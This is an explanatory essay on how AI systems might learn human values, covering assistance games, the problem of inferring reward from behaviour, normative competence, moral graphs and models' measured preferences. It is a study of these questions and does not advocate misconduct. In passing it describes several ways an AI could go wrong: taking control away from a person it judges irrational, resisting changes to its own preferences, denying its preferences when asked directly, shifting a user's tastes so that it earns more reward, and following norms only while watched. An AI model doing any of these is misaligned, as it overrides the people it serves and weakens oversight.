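In an **assistance game**, a person and an AI assistant both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to work by Fern and colleagues and to a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. As in Daniel Dewey's proposal, the assistant updates its probabilities for many possible reward functions as it watches the person act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the assistant learns from an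 action depends on how the person would have acted if she had wanted something else. If she says "that's fine" to everything, the assistant learns nothing from hearing it.

An assistant of this kind has a reason to defer to her. Suppose it is 60% sure that she wants an old hedge removed. Removing it is worth 10 if she does and −20 if she doesn't, so removing it without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant announces its plan and lets her stop it, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Asking serves her best, so the assistant asks without needing a separate rule to obey her.

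The AI has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain of what she wants. When it is 99% sure she wants the hedge removed, acting at once is worth 9.7 and asking first is worth 9.9, a gain of only 0.2. If asking would take time she values at 0.5, the AI will remove the hedge without asking. That is reasonable only if its confidence is justified.

Researchers have made these games much larger and easier to solve. Most earlier work used about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* allows roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the person and the assistant efficient procedures for learning to work together, and guarantees a limit on how far their reward falls short of a fixed fraction of the best joint plan's reward. The guarantee assumes that a reward function exists for the person to know.

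*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether they have one. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought some values have no common measure. If he was right, the AI is trying to estimate something that doesn't exist.

The owner who wants quiet with quiet friends and company with sociable ones shows how this could go wrong. Her assistant again starts with probabilities of 0.7 for quiet and 0.3 for company. It expects someone who wants quiet to stay in 80% of the time, and someone who wants company to stay in 20% of the time. If she stays in for three evenings, the probability that she wants quiet rises to

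0.7 × 0.8³ / (0.7 × 0.8³ + 0.3 × 0.2³) ≈ 0.99

and the assistant has little reason left to ask. But she may just have spent the week with quiet friends. Its designers could prevent this by including a reward function that depends on her company among the candidates. If they leave it out, the assistant will never consider it, however many evenings it observes.

### The cake and the salad

Suppose a woman picks cake over salad 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so β times the difference in reward between cake and salad must be ln 4, or about 1.39. That gives the following possibilities, among others:

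| β | Reward of cake minus reward of salad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| −1 | −1.39 |

If β is −1, she reliably chooses against her own interests, and salad would be better for her. Watching her eat another thousand lunches would make the 80% figure more precise, but it wouldn't show which row is correct. A quantity is **identifiable** if enough data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Here the product of β and the difference in reward is identifiable, but neither factor is identifiable by itself.

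Although the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, the difference between 1.39 and 0.69 matters when an AI compares different parts of her life. Suppose she also picks Spain over France 80% of the time, but chooses holidays more carefully, with β = 2 instead of the β = 1 she has at lunch. Having cake then matters twice as much to her as going to Spain. An AI that assumed one β for everything would infer that they matter equally.

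Getting the sign of β wrong is worse, because the AI would then work against her. A negative β seems less absurd for a gambler who keeps going back to the casino than for someone choosing lunch.

### Why any reward function fits

The problem goes far beyond one parameter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word **planner** for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her skills, habits and biases. If p is her planner, R her reward function and π what she does in every possible situation, then

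p(R) = π

At best, an observer can learn a person's behaviour, π, and must then infer both the planner, p, and the reward function, R, from it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

An AI that can predict everything a woman will do may still not know what she wants. She could be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, she could want nothing and act from habit, or she could want the opposite of everything she does and be perfectly bad at getting it. These accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so the AI can't choose between them by watching her somewhere new. If it can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

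Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't help choose between these accounts. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Since any such pair reproduces the woman's behaviour, its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The strange accounts are hardly longer than the program for her behaviour. The one in which she is perfectly rational, for example, only adds a line that rewards her for whatever she does.

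A sensible account probably needs a longer program, because it has to separate her wishes from her mistakes. For example, it would have to specify how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for things, and why it affects her more with chocolate than with wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is more complex but don't prove it. They do show that any sensible account has an opposite that is about equally simple. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner to cancel it produces this opposite and adds almost nothing to the program. So even if the sensible account were simple, the AI could not use simplicity to decide whether to help her or do the reverse. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

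This also weakens the case for deference. In the hedge example, the owner never stopped the assistant by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an AI decides a person is irrational, it may conclude that the best way to serve her is to take control away from her.

### Assumptions from psychology

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. When a man pats his pockets outside his front door, we conclude that he wants to go in and can't find his key, not that he wants to stay outside and is succeeding. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how well they pursue it. They call these **normative assumptions**, because observation alone can't establish them. They hope that a small set would be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data.

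Psychology could supply some of these assumptions. Owain Evans and colleagues built models that infer a person's preferences together with their biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes soonest. Suppose cake gives the woman 6 units of pleasure immediately, while salad makes her feel 10 units better the next day. She divides each benefit by one plus the number of days she must wait for it. At lunch, cake is worth 6 and salad is worth 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so she chooses cake. If she orders a week ahead, cake is worth 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 and salad is worth 10 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.11, so she chooses salad.

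One reward function now explains both choices, and the AI has some reason to think that salad serves her better even though she usually eats cake. But her choices don't show that her impatience is a bias. She may instead care most about pleasure today, and order salad in advance because she likes to think of herself as healthy. Psychologists can measure how her choices change with the delay, but that doesn't determine whether an AI should follow the choice she makes at lunch or the one she makes a week earlier.

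*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this approach by estimating what language models prefer along with several flaws in how they choose, including imprecision, repeating earlier choices, looking only one step ahead and occasional lapses. It produces a range of plausible preferences instead of a single answer, which better reflects what the data can show. But the range accounts only for flaws the researchers thought to include, and people probably have many more.

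*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* applies a similar idea to comparisons between answers. A fixed β treats every departure from a rater's true preferences as random noise. If β varies with context, choices that probably reflect a bias can count for less. For instance, a developer who knows that raters are easily impressed by confident answers about medicine could lower β for those questions. This should reduce the bias's effect, but it doesn't reveal what the raters would have preferred without the bias.

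An AI could also look at how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he is ahead. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same call. If we could see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, we would know which goal she had. With a real brain, though, we would first have to find out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

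### What recent results can identify

Suppose we grant that a person is rational apart from some noise, and that we know exactly how noisy she is. Her behaviour in one setting still doesn't determine her reward function. In the village, a traveller always stays to talk after the woman has fed him, so on any evening she chooses between cooking and an early night. Here are two reward functions that she might have:

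| | Cooking | Talking afterwards | An early night |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants company | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| She likes cooking | 10 | 0 | 1 |

In both cases an evening with a guest totals 10 and an early night is worth 1, so the two functions predict the same choices. In the city, guests collect their meal and leave, so she goes to bed early if she wants company but keeps cooking if she likes to cook.

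Rawat and Rust give the general rule. We can change a reward function R into

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

without changing what the person does. Here s is her situation, a is her action, s′ is the situation that follows, γ is how much she discounts the future and E is the average over what might happen next. The function h can give any number to any situation. It adds a bonus when she is about to enter a situation and takes the bonus back when she acts in it. In the example, h is 10 when there is a meal on the table and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1. The change makes no difference until actions start to lead somewhere new, as they do when guests leave with the food.

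*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this is a fact about the model, so a better statistical method can't change it. Researchers have to add an assumption. Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in each situation. If they assume that talking is worth 0 and an early night is worth 1, they will conclude that the woman values cooking at 10, and their model will fit her village behaviour perfectly even if she hates cooking. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead considers assumptions such as sparsity, meaning that only a few things are rewarding. Sparsity is often plausible, but it doesn't help here because each function in the table has two nonzero rewards.

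Some predictions are safe without any such assumption. If someone paid the woman enough to raise the value of an early night from 1 to 11, she would usually go to bed under both functions. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can identify a reward function, apart from an added constant, by watching the same agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. An AI that followed the woman to the city could therefore find out whether she had wanted company or liked cooking, if her reward function stayed the same when she moved.

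People may also be mistaken about what they are getting. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees what a person chooses but not how it turns out. Suppose one café serves a good meal 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and a customer misjudges one in five meals, whether good or bad. She will think the better café's meals are good 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and the other's 50% of the time. As she learns which café she prefers, she will behave exactly like a customer who judges every meal correctly and whose cafés serve good meals 74% and 50% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only her choices can do no better than guess which customer she is.

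The result for confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, is more hopeful. The observer arranges for a customer's favourite café to serve her a series of bad meals. An unbiased customer learns from this and stops going, while a strongly biased one keeps going back. If she was confident enough in the café initially, the observer can distinguish the two cases as reliably as it likes with a limited number of bad meals.

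In this model, the only thing a customer can want from a café is a good meal. A real customer who keeps returning because the owner is an old friend would look biased, so the test replaces one assumption about what people want with another. Many people would also object to an assistant that spoiled their lunch to learn how they think.

It is also harder to infer what people want while they are still discovering their own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries different kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If all we know is that her choices become nearly as good on average as always picking her favourite, we can learn that thrillers are her favourite, but not how much she likes comedies or documentaries. If her choices also follow the noisy-choice formula with a known β, and her estimates of what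 she likes become accurate, we can eventually work out how much she likes each kind from how often she chooses it.

### What each account of values implies

If the woman has a stable utility function, there is a right answer, though it is difficult to find. An AI can narrow the possibilities by watching her in more settings and by using what psychologists know about people's mistakes. It will also discover some of its own errors. If it thinks she likes cooking, it will expect her to keep cooking when guests take the food away, and will see that she doesn't. More observation won't rule out that she wants the opposite of everything she does, but a sensible designer can rule that out from the start.

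If her values depend on her history and the people around her, the function an AI infers describes her at one time among particular people. It may still be good enough for choosing tonight's dinner. But comparing her behaviour in two places no longer works as Cao and colleagues intended, since the move may have changed her reward function as well as her surroundings. She may have loved cooking in the village and lost interest in it after moving to the city. An AI that assumed a fixed function would then wrongly conclude that she had only ever wanted company. Including her past and the people around her in the function could solve this in principle, but the AI would need to observe her, or people very like her, in many more circumstances. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers model how preferences change instead of treating them as fixed targets, because people construct their preferences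 partly through interaction, including with AI.

If she is looking for meaning, her choices show how she currently finds it. An AI that saw her only in the village would give hosting a high reward, just as it might give cooking a high reward when she wanted the conversation. It could look for the goal behind her choices by watching what she takes up when hosting no longer gives her meaning. But it would still need a measure of meaning that doesn't come from her choices.

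If inborn drives fix what people value, biology may supply some of the missing assumptions. Under the theorem, someone who pulls her hand off a hot stove could have wanted to be burned and failed. We know pain is unpleasant, so we can reject that account and conclude that her planner works properly, at least in this case. An AI could then assume that she uses the same planner to choose her lunch. Biology is less help in working out what she wants for lunch, because an inborn liking for sugar explains why cake attracts her but doesn't settle whether she would rather be someone who eats salad.

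## Designs that learn values from text, norms and discussion

The woman who usually eats cake could tell her assistant that she would rather be someone who eats salad. People tell one another what they value all the time, in conversation, in books and in complaints about other people. If they also acquire their values this way, an AI could learn a lot from reading and listening that it would miss by only watching what people choose.

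### Learning values by reading

Beren Millidge predicted in 2023 that an AI trained on the same kind of material as people, mostly language, would form value concepts like ours. On his account, a child forms the concept of fairness partly because it helps her predict what people will say. Likewise, a language model that has to continue thousands of arguments about wills, queues and shared bills should predict them better if it can identify which complaints people would think fair.

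Millidge thought that the models of 2023 had already learned a great deal about human values and that larger ones would learn more. He also thought an AI's lack of a body was an advantage. A child's hunger and jealousy often conflict with what her parents teach her, whereas a model can learn what people say about their values without inheriting the drives that make them fall short. But people's writing is an incomplete and flattering record, because they rarely write down their selfish reasons for doing things.

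An AI can know what people value without valuing it, so Millidge thought designers would face four problems: giving the AI accurate concepts of human values, making it pursue them, making them robust to optimisation, and keeping them stable when the AI reflects on them. He expected accurate concepts to be the easiest part, because they improve as models improve. He was least sure about making an AI pursue them, because nobody knew whether training a model on human ratings makes it pursue value concepts it already has or teaches it something new.

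Robustness is a problem because an AI that searches for the best plan tends to pick one it has overrated. Suppose an AI rates ways of dividing an inheritance by how fair they seem. All of them are equally fair and deserve a 5, but its ratings are off by anything from −3 to 3, with every error in that range equally likely. If it picks the higher-rated of two plans, it will overrate its choice by 1 on average, and if it picks the highest-rated of a thousand, by almost 3. Other people may also look for its mistakes, using cunning prompts or persuasive philosophical arguments.

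Stable values matter most if AI systems start to improve themselves. A person who organises her moral beliefs into a system may give up some of them, and an AI that revised its values while building its successor might do the same.

### How coherent are a model's preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that the preferences of large models were surprisingly coherent, even though such models learn from millions of people who disagree. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which event each would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

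They fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers, and the model prefers x to y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the bell curve. If less poverty has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a variance of ½, the model should choose less poverty Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time.

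This formula predicted answers more accurately for more capable models. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices did so in fewer than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate an outcome's utility from a large model's internal activity as it processed the description. These estimates predicted the model's choices almost as well as the fitted function did.

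The preferences of larger models also resembled one another more, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. That fits Millidge's prediction that models absorb values from what they read. Yet some of these preferences are ones that hardly anybody would profess. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how the utility of N units of some good X grows with N, using the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

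with separate values of a and b for each good. Suppose a is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, while b is 2.3 for Japanese lives and 0 for American ones. Saving one person in Japan scores 2.3, and saving ten in the United States scores ln 10, which is also about 2.3. They found roughly this exchange rate in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It also traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny such preferences if somebody asks about them directly.

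Larger models were also less willing to accept futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This would help a model keep good values but make bad ones harder to correct. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result doesn't show that current models resist attempts to change them.

Mazeika and colleagues' method could mistake a preferential gap for indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, so they average over both orders and record a 50–50 preference, which makes their utility functions fit better. But a model with a preferential gap, like the person with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, might answer in the same way. Averaging would hide the gap, but Thornley's test of slightly improving one option could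 reveal it.

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a test of this kind. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 of the outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable. For religious freedom, the versions might range from a faith whose members may pray only at home to one whose members may worship anywhere under legal protection. Models chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model that chooses the fourth version over a statement half of the time should choose the fifth over the same statement at least as often.

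Across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences never went down. The models put 97.3% of pairs from the same ladder in the right order, but they didn't apply that order consistently when they compared the rungs with something else.

The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 92% chance of not going down, only about 61% of sequences would pass (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). The result is therefore consistent with models usually responding sensibly to an improvement, and Ajavi and colleagues found that a rung's position helps to predict a model's choices. However, a model that ignores the improvements altogether also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices changed unusually little from rung to rung.

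Ajavi and colleagues found no sign that size makes models coherent. The small, medium and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41%. When the models reasoned before answering, the scores rose to 58%, 74% and 59%, but the Chinese model GLM-4.5 fell from 80% to 71% with reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues compared a much wider range of sizes, so both groups could be right about the models they tested.

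Scores were lowest for personal freedom and religion, and highest for protecting life and species. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that models may be faithfully reproducing disagreements in their training text. We would expect this if models learn values socially, but people might score no higher on the same ladders.

Models seem more coherent when the choice is narrowly economic. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that must answer with a single token, a word or piece of a word, picks it by the same noisy-choice formula that economists use for people. The models rarely chose in cycles, and they preferred a higher average return at a lower risk. But a model can be coherent in this way and still be swayed by irrelevant features of a question, which the paper treats as a limit on its estimates. The researchers also trained a model to have a known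 aversion to risk, and their method recovered it from choices the model had never seen. This shows that the method can find a utility function that someone has put there, which nobody can check with a person.

An assistant may also use a language model to estimate its user's preferences from her own description of them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses prices to test whether such estimates are consistent. For example, if the model estimates that a kettle is worth £30 to her and a toaster £20, it should also estimate that £10 would make up for getting the toaster instead of the kettle. The paper reports that the model's answers are not consistent in this way. Even if they were, they could still be wrong about her preferences.

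### Acting on a preference

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the rankings carry over to other questions, but naming a painting is still only a stated preference.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They fitted a utility function to the choices of seven models, and it predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In the instructions, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. Sometimes the model ranked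 that outcome high, and sometimes low. Other language models judged the pieces without seeing the promise.

Pieces written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote no better when the outcome was saving 1,000 lives than when they were offered no outcome. Yet they could do better, since pieces written after a plea for their best effort won 76.8% of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped.

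This is good evidence that a coherent ranking needn't motivate behavior, but it covers only one kind of motivation. A conscientious translator might do equally good work for every client and still turn down a job for a cause she hates. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier research by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did predict which charities the models recommended and which requests they refused.

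One of Zhou and Ackerman's results suggests that training can connect values to behaviour. When the prize would fund something harmful, models wrote worse pieces, which won only 40.5% of comparisons with pieces written for no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. Perhaps that training made the models reluctant in a way that reading about harm would not have. Alternatively, the harmful text may simply have disrupted their writing.

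Developers can quite easily change what a model says it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played Americans with profiles drawn from census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it had not seen. But it named its own top-ranked outcome in only 30% of open questions, down from 36.6% before the training, so its stated preferences were still a poor predictor of its other answers.

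### Standards for a role

Another approach is to teach an AI what people are entitled to expect from an AI in its role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a role should negotiate and agree on its standards. A tutor should help a pupil understand her homework even if she would prefer to copy the answers. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which includes caring about what its user wants without treating her latest wish as decisive.

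Suppose a block of flats has one washing machine, and an AI takes the bookings. On Monday Ben books the Saturday morning slot, and on Friday Ana asks for it. The slot is worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben. An AI that served only Ana would try to take the slot from Ben, and so would one that maximised the residents' total satisfaction, because 10 is more than 6. But the residents' norm is that whoever books first keeps the slot, so an AI that followed the norm would leave Ben's booking alone and perhaps ask whether he would swap.

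The norm keeps bookings reliable, though it may seem to waste 4 units of satisfaction. If the AI instead moved people according to how much they said they wanted a slot, everyone would soon learn to say 10, and nobody could plan a Saturday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to adding up preferences in general because it rewards people for misreporting them. Ben would also have a complaint that the sum leaves out, because he had planned around his booking.

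The residents only need to agree on how to share a washing machine, which is much easier than agreeing on a complete ranking of everything they care about. The AI needs consistent preferences only about bookings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would like to see many such AI systems with different standards, instead of one powerful system that serves the combined preferences of humanity.

They also criticise developers for confusing judgements about a particular standard with overall preferences. One rater may mark an answer down for being rude while another marks it up for being accurate, even though both agree about which answer is politer and which is more accurate. Averaging their ratings combines these separate judgements into a single one that neither rater made.

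### Reading a community's norms

Now suppose Ana wants the machine because her son has been sick all over his bedding. Most residents would probably say she should have it, although nobody wrote down an exception for sick children. An AI that had learned only the booking rule would get this wrong.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argues that rules nearly always have gaps like this. In a 2019 paper, she and Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared the instructions people give AI with contracts, which can't cover every situation either. A removal crew will wait while a funeral passes the gate, even though their contract doesn't tell them to. People use custom and law to fill the gaps in contracts, and Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell want AI to be able to do the same.

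This ability is now called **normative competence**. An AI that has it can work out what a community approves and disapproves of, act accordingly, and justify its actions in terms the community accepts. The booking system could tell Ana that Ben booked first, and change its decision when she and the other residents explain why this case is different. Hadfield has since written a research agenda with Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell on normative competence and the institutions that support it. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on normative competence in language models, cites this agenda.

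An AI would have to notice norms that seem pointless as well as useful ones. In 2018 Hadfield and two colleagues described "silly rules", such as rules about dress, which have no obvious effect on anybody's welfare. They argue that these rules can make a community more stable, because people who see others enforce them learn that the community takes its rules seriously. An AI that ignored every rule without an obvious purpose would miss this benefit, and people around it might wonder which other rules it ignored.

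*NormGym* (2026) tests whether current models can learn norms they haven't been told about. A model joins a group of simulated agents and has to complete a task while working out what the other agents punish. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed the task 95.7% of the time, but did so while keeping the norms only 55.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol managed both 44% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%. Weaker models also forced the agents around them to take longer routes.

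To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely copying, the researchers took eight norms it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody was punished for lacking. The model never mistook this habit for the norm, and it still scored perfectly on six of the eight. This is like seeing that everyone in a village lets guests eat first and hangs their coats on the left, and realising that only the first matters to the villagers. But simulated agents punish violations far more predictably than people do, and a model that follows a norm to avoid punishment may drop it when nobody is watching.

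*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes another way to find norms, by looking for things people do together that their individual desires don't explain. For example, a driver who waits at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning probably doesn't want to wait. The paper also gives a case where enforcing a written rule can go against a community's practice. A moderator who removes every slur from a forum will also remove posts by people who have reclaimed a word used against them. An AI could consider whether it can justify the rule to the people affected, and leave those posts up.

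### The moral graph

An AI can learn from norms what people expect of one another, but a person can follow a norm reluctantly. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, starts from what people find meaningful. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. If you are choosing a restaurant for catching up with an old friend, you need one that is open, but only your wish for one quiet enough for a real conversation reflects what matters to you.

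This use of meaning doesn't require a single hidden goal. Klingefjord and colleagues ask what a person pays attention to when she makes a choice that matters to her, and they keep her answers separate. They don't try to measure how meaningful her life feels or add up her sources of meaning.

The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and the third was about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed each person about how an AI should respond.

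People often began with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The chatbot asked what good thing the slogan was protecting, when they had made a similar choice, or whom they admired for choosing well. It turned their answers into a "values card", with a title and a list of things to pay attention to. Someone who started with religious authority might end up wanting to help the girl find people in her life with more experience and wisdom. Someone who started with a woman's right to choose might want to help her decide without pushing her either way. The two disagree about abortion, but an AI could do both in one conversation. Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

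Klingefjord and colleagues then compared the cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one value to another in a particular situation, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers count the person as wiser if the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one. For example, participants thought it wiser to help people put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints. When most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result, which they call a **moral graph**, had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle.

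To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages by their links. In a simplified version, each value starts with 1 point and passes 85% of its score to the value judged wiser. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then A scores 1, B scores 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85, and C scores 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57. C ranks highest although nobody compared it with A. This lets a few people with relevant experience improve on a popular answer. The evidence for this is encouraging but covers only one value, the one that came up most often among women who had considered an abortion. It rose in the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly under a simple count of votes.

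About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, even if others had judged another one wiser. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran a more conventional process, in which similar groups voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and people rated it lower on every measure of legitimacy. One statement from an earlier exercise of that kind was "The AI should always do the right thing", which is too vague to give an AI much guidance.

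The agreement about wisdom is harder to interpret. The researchers had GPT-4 write each story to make the change seem like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One could test this by writing an equally convincing story in which someone moves from the second value back to the first. If people approved of that too, they would be judging the storytelling. The researchers also report that participants were as likely to approve of cards from other questions as from their own (38.3% and 38.2%), and conclude that the values apply to new situations. The result could equally mean that the cards are so agreeable that they seem to suit any question.

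The study also doesn't show how an AI would behave after learning from the graph, because the researchers hadn't yet trained one. A developer could ask raters to score a model's answers by how well they follow the wisest value for each situation, and then train the model on those scores in the usual way. But the developer still wouldn't know whether the model cares about the value or only produces answers that score well, which is the problem Millidge raises.

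*Full-Stack Alignment* extends this approach from chatbots to institutions. It proposes AI that helps people clarify and pursue their own values, AI that adapts to social norms, and AI that negotiates agreements that benefit both sides. It warns that without these abilities, future agents might turn a minor trade dispute into threats of sanctions and cyberattacks.

### Unjust norms and lasting disagreements

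A community's norms can be bad. Suppose nurses at a hospital know they mustn't contradict surgeons, and one nurse sees that a surgeon has marked the wrong leg. An AI that learned the hospital's norms from approval and disapproval would learn that it should keep quiet.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that the right standard is one that everybody affected could accept, and no patient would accept this one. That answer is good here because the patient's interest is obvious. In other cases, somebody has to decide who counts as affected and what they would agree to, and people who already have power are likely to run the negotiation. For example, medieval serfs who had learned to value obedience could sincerely agree to an unfair arrangement.

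Designers can reduce this danger by building AI that can describe a norm without necessarily following it. An AI at the hospital needs to know that the staff don't contradict surgeons, if only so that it can warn the surgeon tactfully. But an AI that can overrule a norm needs some other basis for deciding when to do so. That basis might be the law, a wider agreement or an intuition that nearly all societies share, any of which can also be wrong.

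Groups also disagree with one another. Having many AI systems with different standards helps when each group can follow its own rules, as two blocks of flats can when sharing their washing machines, but not when both sides have to live with the same decision. For example, if a teenager tells her school's AI tutor that she has been skipping meals, her parents may think it should tell them, while she may want it to keep her secret. Both have a stake in what the tutor does, and there may be no norm that both accept.

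The moral graph can sometimes resolve such a conflict with a value that both sides think wiser than their own, such as helping the girl to tell her parents herself. Klingefjord and colleagues left out the conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of cases, and let the AI use its discretion there. They also expect that some questions will really be about who has power over whom, which their method can't resolve. All their participants were American, so the 4% figure may be a poor guide to how often people from very different cultures would fail to agree.

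Even if people learn their values from one another, that alone is no reason to build AI that learns the same way. Social learning has produced feuds and persecution as well as fairness and hospitality. It works as well as it does partly because people need one another. A child who bullies her friends loses them, and an adult who cheats his neighbours has to go on living beside them. An AI that doesn't need people could learn exactly what they disapprove of and have no reason to care.

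The case for these designs has to rest on what they can do. A system that reads about values, picks up local customs or listens to people's reasons can learn things that are hard to infer from choices, such as why Ben should keep his booking and why a sick child changes that. It can use this knowledge as an interpreter uses a language, without growing up as a child does. It may not act on this knowledge, however, and the experiments with competitions and simulated communities suggest that designers should test directly whether it does.

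## When the AI changes the values it is learning

An assistant that discusses careers, family and fairness with its users every day may change their values. If people learn what to want from those they talk with, they also learn it from the assistant, and some of the values it learns from them will be ones it taught them.

Most methods of value learning let the AI be unsure about a person's reward function, but they assume that the function doesn't change while the AI learns it.

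### A taste that pays better

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In a simplified version of their model, the reward for an action is

R(s, a; θ)

where s is the situation, a is the AI's action and θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's action can change θ as well as s. One action may therefore be worth a lot to a person in one state of mind and nothing to her in another, and designers have to decide which state of mind keeps the score.

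Suppose a woman likes folk songs, and her music assistant can serve that taste for a reward of 5 a day. It could instead spend a day playing her nothing but dance music. She gets nothing out of that day, but from the next morning she likes dance music, and the assistant can serve her new taste for 9 a day. Over ten days, folk songs earn 10 × 5 = 50. If we score each day by the taste she then has, the shift earns 0 + 9 × 9 = 81. Other ways of scoring give other answers:

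| Which taste keeps the score | Play folk songs | Shift her to dance music |
|---|---|---|
| Her original taste | 50 | 0 |
| Her taste on each day | 50 | 81 |
| Her taste on the last day | 50 | 90 |

The last total is 90 because, looking back with her new taste, she would give even the first day a 9.

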